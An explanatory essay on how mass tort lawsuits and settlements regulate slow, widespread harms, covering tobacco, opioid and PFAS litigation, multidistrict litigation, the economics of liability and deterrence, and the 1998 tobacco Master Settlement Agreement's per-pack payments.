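# Mass tort lawsuits and settlements as a way of regulating slow, widely spread harms

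## How can a lawsuit regulate a slow, widespread harm?

A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order the wrongdoer to pay damages or change its conduct. In a mass tort, many people or governments sue over harm from the same product or conduct. Most tort law concerns compensation for past injuries, but in the United States, mass tort settlements have also come to work as regulation. In 1998, for example, cigarette makers settled with 46 states and agreed to restrict their advertising and pay about $206 billion. Asbestos manufacturers, opioid makers and distributors, fossil fuel companies and the social media company Meta have faced broadly similar litigation. Artificial intelligence may raise the same problem, since some of its harms could accumulate through ordinary use without a single accident.

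### Why an ordinary lawsuit fits badly

Slow, widespread harms accumulate, and years or decades pass between the conduct and the injury. There are many victims, and several companies contribute to the harm, often along with the victims' own habits. Most victims lose too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit. Ordinary tort suits work best in the opposite situation, such as when a driver hits a cyclist. The cyclist has one person to sue, one event to prove and one hospital bill to show the court.

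PFAS are a family of industrial chemicals that manufacturers have used in non-stick pans, clothing and food packaging. They break down extremely slowly and build up in living things, and most people now carry some in their bodies, according to Dunning (2025), in *Protecting Communities from Harm*. Suppose a woman who has drunk contaminated water for twenty years develops high cholesterol, one of the conditions linked to PFAS. She must prove general causation, meaning that the chemicals can raise cholesterol, and specific causation, meaning that they raised hers. She must also show whose chemicals reached her tap. The expert witnesses would probably cost more than she could hope to recover. If a hundred thousand neighbours were in her position, none of them would have a suit worth filing, even though their combined loss would be large.

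The strength of these features varies from case to case. A smoker with lung cancer has lost a great deal, but for forty years the cost of proving the case was enough to protect the cigarette companies.

### How a mass tort usually unfolds

Mass torts tend to begin with individual plaintiffs who lose. Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, follow American tobacco litigation from 1954, when a factory worker with lung cancer sued R.J. Reynolds. Smokers and their families brought hundreds of claims over the next four decades (estimates run from about 275 to more than 800), and none produced a lasting win. Engstrom and Rabin attribute this mainly to cost and to a culture in which juries tended to hold smokers responsible for smoking. Plaintiffs needed experts in pathology, epidemiology and advertising. The companies refused to settle any case for any amount,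 questioned plaintiffs' neighbours and childhood friends under oath, and obtained secrecy orders that stopped one plaintiff's lawyer from passing documents to the next. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, the best-known case, the plaintiff's side won $400,000 at trial, lost the award on appeal and gave up in 1992, shortly before a retrial, after spending more than $500,000 on expenses.

Early opioid plaintiffs met the same resistance. At least 5,000 people joined the first wave of private suits. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, reportedly spent about $400 million fighting such suits between 2001 and 2006, and its lawyers portrayed the plaintiffs as drug abusers. Some plaintiffs obtained a large settlement in 2007, but Engstrom and Rabin know of no individual who beat the company in court.

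Plaintiffs' odds usually improve when evidence emerges from inside the company. Some of it comes from whistleblowers, as it did in tobacco from 1993, and some from discovery, the pre-trial stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. A single small case can uncover enough evidence. Wilbur Tennant, a West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont plant, sued the company in 1999 over what turned out to be PFAS. His lawyer, Rob Bilott, obtained records showing that DuPont knew of at least some of the toxic effects, and after the case settled in 2001 he sent a brief on them to federal agencies. According to Dunning, this helped regulators investigate and led to a series of suits against DuPont and its competitors. In tobacco, internal records showed that companies had manipulated nicotine levels and cultivated teenagers as "replacement"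 smokers. The records gave juries a reason to consider what the companies had hidden, when earlier they might have considered only why the smoker ignored the risk.

Better evidence brings more plaintiffs, and their lawyers need a way to combine the claims. They can file a class action, a single case on behalf of many people. In 1994 about sixty law firms tried to bring one for some 90 million tobacco claimants, but a federal appeals court rejected the class in 1996, largely because the relevant state laws varied too much. Congress and the Supreme Court have since made class actions harder to bring. Multidistrict litigation, or MDL, is now more common. In an MDL, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (JPML) sends similar federal suits from across the country to one judge for pre-trial work.

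Each claim in an MDL remains a separate case and in principle returns to its home court for trial, but hardly any do. JPML's *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation* counts about 1.31 million suits gathered into MDLs between 1968 and September 2025, of which the panel had sent back 17,678. Nearly all the other finished suits ended in the MDL court, mostly without a trial. On 30 September 2025, open MDLs held 197,118 suits, more than a third of the 526,581 cases of all kinds pending in the federal district courts, according to U.S. Courts figures. The MDL over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder alone held 68,914 suits in August 2026, according to JPML's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026).

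No judge can try that many cases, so the court may hold bellwether trials, in which a jury hears one or a few test cases and both sides use the verdicts to estimate what the rest are worth. Stanford Law School's *Bellwether Trials* points out that these estimates can be misleading because each side tries to get its own strongest cases heard first, whether or not they resemble the others. Still, the trials seem to help resolve cases faster. In *Estimating the Impact of Case Management in MDLs*, Helland and Yun (2025) found that a bellwether process raised the rate at which cases ended by 13 to 25 per cent in MDLs from 1992 to 2017.

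Helland and Yun found a larger effect, of 30 per cent or more, from Lone Pine orders, which require each plaintiff to produce evidence of exposure, injury and causation by a deadline or risk dismissal. Most of the effect came late in the litigation, and settlements consistently rose. This suggests that judges use the orders at least partly to push reluctant plaintiffs into a deal that other lawyers have already negotiated, and not only for their intended purpose of weeding out weak claims. Such claims are a real problem in MDLs because an extra client costs a law firm almost nothing.

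Governments often sue after individuals have tried and failed. Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994, and by the summer of 1997 most other states had followed. More than 2,700 states, counties, cities and tribes had sued over opioids by the time Engstrom and Rabin wrote. The order of events varies, and some cases skip a stage. The tobacco states sued mainly in their own courts, outside any MDL, while most of the governments suing over opioids had their cases before one federal judge in Ohio.

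If all this succeeds, it ends in a global settlement, which is one agreement or a set of agreements meant to resolve nearly all the claims. The company pays the plaintiffs, often over many years, and accepts conduct terms, which are requirements to do or stop doing certain things. Three large opioid distributors, for instance, agreed to detect and block suspicious orders from pharmacies. In return, the plaintiffs give a release, a promise not to sue again over the same conduct.

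The release is much of what the company is paying for. Defendants in mass litigation want a final resolution even at considerable cost, Helland and Yun note, and the plaintiffs' lead lawyers have their own reasons to settle, because judges influence both their fees and their chances of leading the next case. A company may therefore settle a claim it could have won, and a plaintiff may accept less than a jury would have given. When a settlement sets the rules for an industry, those rules reflect this bargaining as well as the merits of the claims.

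### Who may sue, and who does the work

The remedies a court can order depend on who is suing and under what law. An injured person sues for damages, such as medical bills, lost wages and compensation for pain, and must prove that the product caused that injury. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue under consumer protection law, where the central question is whether the company deceived the public. The attorney general can also sue on behalf of the state's residents as a whole (*parens patriae*). Cities and counties often rely on public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. A plaintiff who proves a nuisance can ask for abatement, which is money or action to reduce a continuing harm rather than compensate for past injury. Governments usually plead several of these claims together, and in the opioid cases they added fraud, racketeering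 and unjust enrichment.

Tobacco companies defeated many smokers' lawsuits by arguing that the smokers had chosen the risk. They could not make that argument against a state, as Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, liked to point out. Moore sued for the money Mississippi had spent treating poor smokers, and argued that the industry's deception had wronged the public as well as the people who fell ill. Nobody had tested that theory in court, but it survived early motions to dismiss, which opened the companies' files to discovery. Engstrom and Rabin observe that litigation by governments may deter companies, but it does not compensate the direct victims, who also have no part in the proceedings.

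Private lawyers do much of the work in these public cases, usually for a contingency fee. The firm advances the costs and takes an agreed share of whatever the government recovers, but earns nothing if the case fails. This appeals to states and cities because few public law offices could match the spending of the tobacco industry, whose legal fees exceeded $600 million a year at the height of the state suits. The leading plaintiffs' firms had built up both money and experience in the asbestos litigation of the 1980s. Dunning stresses that governments gain this expertise without putting taxpayers' money at risk.

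*Municipality Litigation* (2025), a report by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform, a business group, criticises law firms that recruit cities and counties as clients and charge widely different rates for similar work. Harris County, Texas, agreed to pay 35 per cent in the opioid litigation, more than double the rate in Dallas County. The report's more serious objection is that a lawyer who takes a share of the money has a reason to prefer a larger payment to stricter conduct terms, even where the public would gain more from a change in the company's behaviour. The tobacco and opioid settlements did contain substantial conduct terms, so this incentive does not always prevail, but it works against the use of lawsuits as regulation.

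### A backstop, or rule-making without a mandate

Regulation by litigation is the use of lawsuits and settlements to set rules for an industry's future conduct. *Regulation by Litigation* (Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak, 2008) distinguishes it from damages awards and ordinary enforcement. Damages may make a company more careful, but they are awarded for past conduct that breached an existing duty. A regulation governs future conduct, covers firms that have done nothing wrong, and can forbid what was previously legal. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sues General Motors over the meaning of a clean-air rule, the suit is ordinary enforcement. If the EPA sues all the major car makers to force a new reading of the rule on them, and they settle on detailed terms for next year's cars, the settlement functions as a regulation.

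Their main example is a set of suits that the EPA filed in 1998 against every company making heavy-duty diesel engines in the United States. The agency had recently changed the emissions standards for these engines and could not yet tighten them, because Congress required each set of standards to stay in force for at least three model years. It alleged that the engines' electronic controllers were illegal "defeat devices", and announced that it would not certify new engines containing them. No manufacturer could afford to lose a year's sales while a court decided. Morriss and colleagues see this as a way around a limit that Congress had set on purpose. The example is imperfect, because the manufacturers had designed engines that detected test conditions and polluted more outside them, and suing over that could fairly be called enforcement.

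The broader case against regulation by litigation is about procedure and authority. An agency that writes a rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court against anyone it affects. A settlement needs only the parties' consent, and judges, who generally welcome settlements, examine it less closely than a contested case. Morriss and colleagues argue that the 1998 tobacco agreement in effect taxed cigarettes, which no attorney general has the power to do. They also object that a settlement binds only those who sign it, and that new cigarette companies outside the agreement took market share from those inside. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform makes a similar complaint about lawsuits by local governments, arguing that a small county and its hired lawyers may end up influencing policy for a national industry.

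Defenders of these lawsuits see them as a backstop for regulatory agencies, which may lack information or staff, respond slowly, or fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. Dunning argues that courts are less prone to these failures. A plaintiff can demand a company's records without a legislative majority or an agency's permission. Both sides have an interest in the answer. The Chamber represents companies that such suits target, and an endowment of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, paid for Dunning's report and reviewed its content. Engstrom and Rabin accept that tort law is slow, blunt, unpredictable and undemocratic, but they reject the idea that one must choose between litigation and regulation, since a lawsuit can sometimes prompt a legislature to act.

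The value of regulating through a lawsuit depends largely on what would have happened without it. Morriss and colleagues see no public benefit in this kind of regulation because legislation or ordinary rule-making could achieve anything a settlement does. Legislatures do have that power, but they may not use it. In the tobacco litigation, the parties first proposed a $368.5 billion deal in 1997 that would have raised cigarette taxes and placed nicotine under the Food and Drug Administration. The deal needed approval from Congress, which never gave it. The agreement the parties signed the next year without Congress was smaller, and it left the agency's powers unchanged because no company or attorney general could expand them.

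## When should liability work, in theory?

The economic case for liability is that a firm that must pay for the harm it causes will prevent that harm whenever prevention costs less. Suppose a chemical plant has a 5 per cent chance of a leak that would do $100 million of damage to its neighbours, and a $1 million valve would cut the chance to 2 per cent. On average the valve saves the neighbours $3 million, but it saves the plant's owner nothing unless the owner has to pay for leaks. An owner who has to pay will buy the valve even if no official knows that such valves exist.

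In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) models a firm that spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. If the firm pays h after every accident, this total is also its own expected cost, so it chooses that level of care.

Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence, which courts use more often, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell shows that both rules can produce the right level of care, but that negligence lets firms do too much business. A careful firm pays nothing for the harm that remains, so its prices leave that harm out and customers buy more than they otherwise would. A harm that comes from the volume of ordinary use could therefore continue even if every firm were careful.

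Customers can sometimes discipline a firm without a lawsuit by paying less for a product they know to be dangerous. They cannot do this if they underestimate the danger, which is likely when the illness comes decades after the purchase.

### Liability or regulation?

A regulator could also order the plant to fit the valve. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983; published 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical tort, while serious hazards to health and the environment usually call for regulation.

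Firms generally know more than officials about their own operations. Shavell (1983) points out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that a regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. The safest firms then spend too much on care and the most dangerous spend too little. Under liability, each firm can adjust its care to the risk it knows it creates.

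Slow harms weaken this advantage. A manufacturer may understand its product's chemistry, but a 30 per cent rise in a common disease shows up only in studies of large populations, which a public health agency is often better placed to run. Liability can also discourage a firm from looking for harm, since a study that finds it may become evidence for plaintiffs. *Outrageous Fortune and the Criminalization of Mass Torts* (Nagareda 1998) discusses a solution proposed by the legal scholar Margaret Berger. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove general causation if a company had failed to test its product properly or to share what it knew.

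A more obvious weakness of liability is that the company responsible may be unable to pay. A slow harm can affect so many people that no company could compensate them all, and the company may shrink or fail in the years before the claims arrive.

Many injurers are also never sued. Shavell gives health and environmental risks as his main examples, because the harm may be hard to trace to its source or spread too thinly for anyone to sue. Such suits could still benefit society. In his example, a victim is certain to lose $100 unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution, which would cut the chance of harm to 1 per cent. Suing costs the victim $200, so the victim never sues, the injurer never takes the precaution, and society loses $100. If the injurer expected a suit, it would spend the $1, and the total expected cost, including the occasional lawsuit, would be $4. The victim has no reason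 to consider this benefit, because it comes from the threat of suing and goes to other people.

Liability is inexpensive to run when accidents are rare, because nobody pays for a court case until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to write rules and check compliance throughout an industry. But court cases are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. If pollution harms millions of people continuously, he expects that measuring each person's loss in court would cost more than the alternatives. Multidistrict litigation reduces this expense but does not remove it.

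Slow, widespread harms therefore do badly on three of the four tests, and the result on the fourth, knowledge, varies. This is a strong argument for regulation where a competent regulator is willing to act. In Shavell's model, using both methods is usually best, with a standard as the minimum and liability to push the more dangerous firms above it. But adding liability to a well-chosen standard achieves nothing if firms are very unlikely to be sued or have very few assets.

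Where the legislature has set no standard, even weak liability is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the care and the litigation. But liability may also prevent useful activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts' mistakes make liability unpredictable, which discourages firms from entering a market or innovating. They would sometimes protect a firm completely from lawsuits if it meets a safety standard.

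### Will the firm be deterred?

A firm that cares only about money is deterred if

qD/(1+r)^T > G

where G is what it gains from the conduct, D is the damages it might have to pay, q is the chance that it ever pays them, T is the number of years before it does, and r is its discount rate, the annual return it could earn on its money elsewhere.

Suppose a company can gain $50 million today by selling a product that will do $400 million of harm in 20 years, and has a 30 per cent chance of having to pay for that harm. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the harm is equivalent to about $103 million today, and 30 per cent of that is $31 million. The company sells the product because it expects to gain $19 million, even though society as a whole, including the company, ends up $53 million worse off.

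The decision would change if the chance of paying rose to 49 per cent, or if the harm and the judgment both came within 12 years. The gap between $31 million and $103 million comes entirely from the 70 per cent chance of escaping payment. Delay doesn't add to it, because the harm is as distant as the payment. Delay does create a gap when people are hurt long before the company pays. If the same harm occurred in year 5, it would be worth $285 million today, but even a certain judgment in year 20 would still cost only $103 million in today's money, unless the court added interest. The executives who made the decision would probably have retired by year 20.

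One remedy is to multiply the damages by 1/q. If the company has a 30 per cent chance of paying, the multiplier is 3.33 and the damages become $1.33 billion. The company's expected liability rises to $103 million, equal to the harm, and it drops the product. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award extra damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A firm that dumps waste at night would therefore pay more than one that caused the same harm in plain view.

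American courts base punitive damages mainly on how reprehensible the conduct was, rather than on a multiplier of this kind. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. That limit would allow a multiplier of 3.33, but probably not the multiplier of 20 needed for a company with a 5 per cent chance of paying. The court would also have to estimate q, which means guessing how many people could have sued but didn't. The chance of punishment usually falls as a defendant behaves better, according to *Deterrence and Damages*, so a multiplier based on each defendant's own chance creates different incentives from one based on the average.

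### When the firm cannot pay

Now suppose the company has only $60 million left when the judgment comes. D in the formula is then capped at $60 million, whether the court orders $400 million or $1.33 billion. The company's expected liability today is less than $5 million. Even if it were certain to lose in court, the figure would be only $15.5 million, well below the $50 million gain, so the multiplier cannot deter it.

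A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets or too little insurance to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000. That person has no more reason to avoid it than to avoid one costing $30,000. Such parties take too little care and enter dangerous lines of business that they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost. Too little care is less of a problem under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care isn't liable, and a firm whose assets fall only somewhat short of the harm will still find taking reasonable care worthwhile.

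The law can put a parent company's or lender's assets at stake by making it liable as well, which gives it a reason to supervise the firm. The law can also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but this shuts out some firms whose activities are worthwhile. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Some operators could afford to pay $100,000 but not several million.

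A tax equal to the expected harm avoids this difficulty. Shavell notes that a firm with $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage could never pay the damages, but it could pay a $10,000 tax. In the example above, a tax of $103 million at the start would stop the company from selling the product, whatever its finances 20 years later. But someone would have to estimate the harm in advance, and only a legislature can impose a tax.

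### Proving that the product caused the illness

The value of q also depends on what claimants can prove. Epidemiologists describe the effect of an exposure by its relative risk, or RR, which is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among similar people without the exposure. If nothing else distinguishes one patient from another, the probability that the exposure caused a particular patient's disease is roughly

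(RR − 1)/RR

Suppose 130 of a product's 10,000 users develop a disease, compared with 100 in a matching group of 10,000 non-users. The relative risk is 1.3, and the probability that the product caused any one patient's disease is 0.3/1.3, or about 23 per cent. Civil courts normally require a probability above 50 per cent. All 130 patients therefore lose and the company pays nothing, although the product made about 30 of them ill. Shavell points out that a firm that expects to stay below the threshold has no reason to reduce the risk.

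A relative risk of 2 gives a probability of causation of exactly 50 per cent. Above that, the error is too much compensation instead of too little. At a relative risk of 2.5, there would be 250 patients, each with a 60 per cent probability of causation, and all of them could win even though 100 would have fallen ill anyway.

Some courts have applied this arithmetic directly. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court rejected claims that the morning-sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, partly because none of the plaintiffs' epidemiologists said that it more than doubled the risk. Other courts let a claimant add personal evidence, such as the absence of other risk factors. Lifelong smokers with lung cancer pass the test easily, because their risk is many times that of non-smokers. It is much harder to pass for claimants with common diseases that have many causes.

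Companies can also pay heavily without good evidence that they caused any harm. Nagareda describes how Dow Corning, the leading maker of silicone breast implants, went bankrupt although research had largely failed to link the implants to the connective tissue diseases that plaintiffs blamed on them. He attributes this mainly to the company's fear that jurors would punish it for ignoring early suspicions, whatever the science showed. Nagareda thinks ignoring such suspicions may deserve condemnation, but that political institutions should decide whether it does, because tort law requires proof of harm.

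### Ways around the threshold

Market-share liability is one of several ways courts and legislatures have tried to hold companies responsible when individual proof fails. It helps people who know which product hurt them but not who made it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California applied it to DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and most daughters could not find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The court let a plaintiff sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug and recover from each in proportion to its market share, unless that company could prove it had not supplied her mother.

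Over many cases, market-share liability should make each company pay for roughly the harm it caused. Shavell observes that this requires the products to be equally dangerous, because a firm that sold a safer version would otherwise pay too much. New York adopted a form of market-share liability for DES in 1989, but the Supreme Court of Illinois rejected the idea the next year. Pennsylvania's highest court refused in 1997 to extend it to lead paint, partly because the paint in the house could have been applied at any time over a century and manufacturers' pigments differed in toxicity. Market-share liability also doesn't help the 130 patients above, who know who made the product but cannot show that it made them ill.

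Under proportional liability, each patient would receive 23 per cent of his or her loss, and the company would pay the equivalent of 30 full losses, which is the harm it did. This result holds generally if the court can estimate the probabilities correctly. If p is the chance that the firm causes the harm and c is the chance that something else does, a victim appears with probability c + p and receives the fraction p/(c + p) of the loss. The firm's expected payment is p times the loss, as it would be if everyone knew the cause.

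The drawback is that the 100 people whom the product did not hurt receive compensation, while the 30 whom it did hurt receive less than a quarter of what they lost. Smaller awards also make it harder to cover the cost of suing. Pelled, in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*, points out that several doctrines already discount a remedy by its probability. Many American states, for instance, let patients recover damages for a reduced chance of survival after a doctor misses a diagnosis, although the Supreme Court of Texas refused to allow this in 1993.

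Britain's highest court adopted proportional liability in 2006 for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, when a victim had worked for several negligent employers. Each employer would pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma the same year, because victims who could not collect from employers that had gone out of business stood to lose much of their compensation.

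A government can avoid the individual threshold by suing over costs across a whole population. If treating each case of the disease costs a public health programme $50,000, the 30 extra cases cost it $1.5 million, and the government can calculate this without identifying the patients. Mississippi's tobacco suit used similar reasoning. This approach also combines losses that are too small for anyone to sue over separately. But several federal appeals courts dismissed similar suits by union health funds over the cost of treating smokers because the funds' losses were too indirect. In 2008, the Supreme Court of Rhode Island overturned the state's victory against lead paint makers because the companies no longer controlled the pigment when it poisoned children.

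Medical monitoring lets people who have been dangerously exposed but are not yet ill claim the cost of regular tests. It shortens T in the deterrence formula because the company pays before the disease appears, when it is more likely to still have the money. Monitoring is useful only if a test can catch the disease early enough to help, and the cost of testing may be much smaller than the eventual harm. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for monitoring to a railway worker with heavy asbestos exposure and no symptoms, partly because it feared a flood of similar claims. State courts disagree. Massachusetts allowed Marlboro smokers to seek the cost of chest scans from Philip Morris in 2009, but New York rejected a very similar claim against the same company in 2013.

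### Insurance as a private regulator

Liability insurance can turn the risk of a distant court judgment into a yearly premium. An insurer has to pay if its customer does harm, so it has reason to charge dangerous firms more and to make cover conditional on safety measures. In Shavell's model, a firm with full cover takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful it is. If the insurer cannot observe this, the firm has little reason to be careful. For example, an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but it may struggle to judge how well the plant trains its operators. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether for fear that it would reduce care.

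Firms that couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause have the least reason to buy liability insurance. If a person with $30,000 might cause a $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium for full insurance would cover losses that the victim would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make policyholders more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful if insurers cannot.

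Compulsory insurance alone would not stop the company in the worked example. A fair premium for full cover would be $31 million, because the insurer also has only a 30 per cent chance of having to pay. That is far more than the $5 million the company expects to pay without insurance, but less than its $50 million gain. Stopping the company would take both compulsory insurance and a damages multiplier, but some states do not allow insurance to cover punitive damages.

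Slow harms are also difficult to price. Insurers rely heavily on past claims to set premiums, and a product that takes 20 years to make people ill produces no claims for most of that time. For much of the twentieth century, American firms bought "occurrence" policies, which cover harm that happens during the policy year even if the claim comes decades later. Insurers therefore faced asbestos and pollution claims in the 1980s under old policies whose premiums had not reflected those risks. Firms had received no warning through their premiums while they could still have changed their conduct.

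*The Insurance Effects of Regulation by Litigation* concludes that lawsuits affect insurance most when the liability is potentially large and nobody predicted it. They mostly affect later customers, who face higher premiums or lose their cover. From 1986, the standard American business policy excluded most pollution claims. Insurers also sold more "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims that arrive during the policy period, so an insurer has little reason to ask what a product will do in 20 years. A wealthy firm without cover has good reason to be careful because it bears the whole risk, but a poor firm may have too little of its own money at stake and no insurer watching it.

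## What did the tobacco settlement change?

The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement works much like a tax on nearly every pack of cigarettes sold in the United States. The largest cigarette makers promised 46 states $206 billion over the first 25 years, and the payments continue for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately for a total of $36.8 billion.

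### Why the states got a settlement

No state won a verdict. Mississippi settled just before trial, and Minnesota settled during trial. A court had dismissed Iowa's suit and Alabama never filed one, yet both took a share of the money (Viscusi and Hersch 2009, *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*). The state claims worked as a threat, and it is hard to know how they would have done in court.

The states' lawsuits had real weaknesses. The states sued mainly for what they had spent on smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Like individual smokers, they had to show that the companies had done something wrong, such as hiding the risks. They then attributed every smoking-related bill to that wrongdoing, as if nobody would have smoked otherwise.

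Another difficulty was that smokers tend to die early, which saves public money. Viscusi had estimated that each pack added 58 cents to the country's medical costs but saved $1.26 in pensions and 24 cents in nursing home care. After counting other items, such as lost taxes on earnings, he found a net saving of 32 cents a pack, leaving out what the lost years were worth to the smokers. Mississippi asked its court to exclude this argument before the companies had raised it, calling it "utterly repugnant to a civilized society".

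The states suing the tobacco companies did not have to rebut the argument that smokers had chosen to smoke, or prove what had caused any one patient's cancer. The sums at stake were also large enough to pay for long litigation.

The companies had their own reason to settle, because signs of a deal raised their share prices. They had never paid an individual smoker's claim, and investors expected the threat of litigation to end with the state suits. But smokers could still sue, alone or in class actions, because the release covers only the states' past and future claims. In the following years, juries awarded punitive damages of $3 billion and $28 billion to individual smokers and $145 billion to a class of Florida smokers. The companies appealed, and a court overturned the Florida award, but thousands of smokers could still use the jury's findings on addiction and misconduct in their own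 suits.

Viscusi and Hersch think the settlement encouraged such verdicts by making the plaintiffs' lawyers rich enough to bring more cases and by getting jurors used to awards in the billions of dollars. Minnesota's separate deal also put the companies' internal documents online, where any later plaintiff could use them.

### Limits on marketing

The agreement bars the companies from aiming advertising at young people, using cartoon characters, advertising outdoors, selling merchandise that carries cigarette brands, or paying to have their products appear in films and television programmes. They may sponsor some events, within limits. They had to close their two main trade associations, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, and stop lobbying against measures to reduce youth smoking. Some of these terms required little change. R.J. Reynolds, for example, had retired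 Joe Camel, the best-known cigarette cartoon, a year before the agreement.

The companies first moved their advertising to places the agreement did not cover. Their spending on advertising and promotion rose by 22 per cent in 1999, with increases of 73 per cent in newspapers, 34 per cent in magazines and 64 per cent in direct mail, according to *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*, which compares China with several other countries. But Viscusi and Hersch found that by 2005, spending on newspaper, magazine and outdoor advertising had fallen steeply from its 1998 level.

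Total marketing spending nevertheless rose to about $13 billion in 2005. Discounts, coupons and offers such as two packs for the price of one made up 93 per cent of that total, up from 76 per cent in 1998. Critics of the settlement often cite the increase in spending as proof that the limits failed, which is misleading because advertising in the usual sense had become a small part of the budget. The discounts may still have weakened the settlement by offsetting some of the price rise that was supposed to discourage smoking.

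The settlement also paid for advertising against cigarettes by funding a national foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, whose "truth" campaign targets teenagers and young adults. *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* concludes that the campaign's return on each dollar is similar to that of other tobacco prevention campaigns.

### How the payments work as a tax

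A company that owes a fixed sum for past misconduct has no particular reason to raise its prices. It was presumably already charging whatever earned it the most, and the debt is the same however many packs it sells. The tobacco payments are different because they depend on future sales. Ciliberto and Kuminoff (2010), in *Public Policy and Market Competition*, give the main part of the formula, which can be written as

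payment = S × [1 − 0.98a(1 − Q/Q₁₉₉₇)]

where S is the sum scheduled for the year, a is the share of it that varies with sales, Q is the number of packs sold that year and Q₁₉₉₇ is the number sold in 1997. If the whole sum varies with sales (a = 1) and sales are 10 per cent below their 1997 level, the companies pay 9.8 per cent less than scheduled.

Each extra pack therefore costs the companies 0.98aS/Q₁₉₉₇. In 2002 about $10.8 billion of the scheduled payments varied with sales, and Americans had bought roughly 24 billion packs in 1997, so the charge was 44 cents a pack. Viscusi and Hersch estimate the charge at 40 cents for 2004 to 2007, with 33 cents from the Master Settlement Agreement and the rest from the four separate deals.

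The scheduled sum also rises every year by 3 per cent or the rate of inflation, whichever is higher, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, explains. At 3 per cent a year, the charge on each pack doubles in about 24 years.

The agreement's cost per pack has risen to roughly 63 to 92 cents, based on the latest figures from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), which helps the states run the agreement. NAAG's *Payments to States since Inception through April 21, 2026* (2026) records $5.07 billion paid in 2026, and its *MSAI Shipments and Total Market 1999-2025* (2026) shows that the original companies sold 109.9 billion cigarettes, or about 5.5 billion packs, in 2025. Dividing the payments by those packs gives 92 cents, which is somewhat too high because companies that joined the agreement later also pay into it. Dividing by all 8 billion packs on the market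 gives 63 cents, which is too low because some of those packs came from companies outside the agreement. The four separate settlements add perhaps another 17 cents a pack to the original companies' costs.

Smokers pay the cost of the settlement through higher cigarette prices. The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed, and by the end of 2002 the average price had risen by more than a dollar since 1997, not counting increases in state and federal taxes. Sloan and Trogdon, in *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, also found that prices rose by more than the settlement cost, which can happen in a market with only a few large sellers. In their data, from 1990 to 2002, a $1 increase in a state's cigarette tax raised the retail price by $1.38.

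This charge is a poor way to make companies pay for past wrongs. Much of the bill fell on people who were still smoking, including many whom the companies had misled. The charge also has little to do with fault. Viscusi and Hersch note that a new company selling a completely safe cigarette would still have to pay it. The charge makes more sense as a way to reduce smoking, because a higher price discourages people from buying cigarettes and a lump sum would not. It probably also brought the states more money than a lump sum, which could not have exceeded what the companies were able to pay at the time.

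### Did it protect the large companies?

If the charge had applied only to the companies that signed, any other company could have undercut them by about 40 cents a pack. The agreement dealt with this by having each state pass an escrow law. A company that doesn't sign must put a similar amount per pack into a locked account, as security in case the state sues it. It may get the money back after 25 years. By mid-2003, about 40 more companies had joined.

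The states have a strong incentive to enforce these laws. If the companies in the agreement lose market share to outsiders, they can claim a reduction in what they owe, and a state avoids the reduction only by showing that it enforced its escrow law diligently. The states and the companies have argued about enforcement for more than twenty years. In 2013 arbitrators found that nine states had enforced their laws diligently in 2003 and six had not. The Seattle Medium's *Washington State To Receive $66 Million From Philip Morris* reports that Washington state settled its dispute with R.J. Reynolds and other companies for more than $277 million in 2025, and with Philip Morris for about $66 million in 2026.

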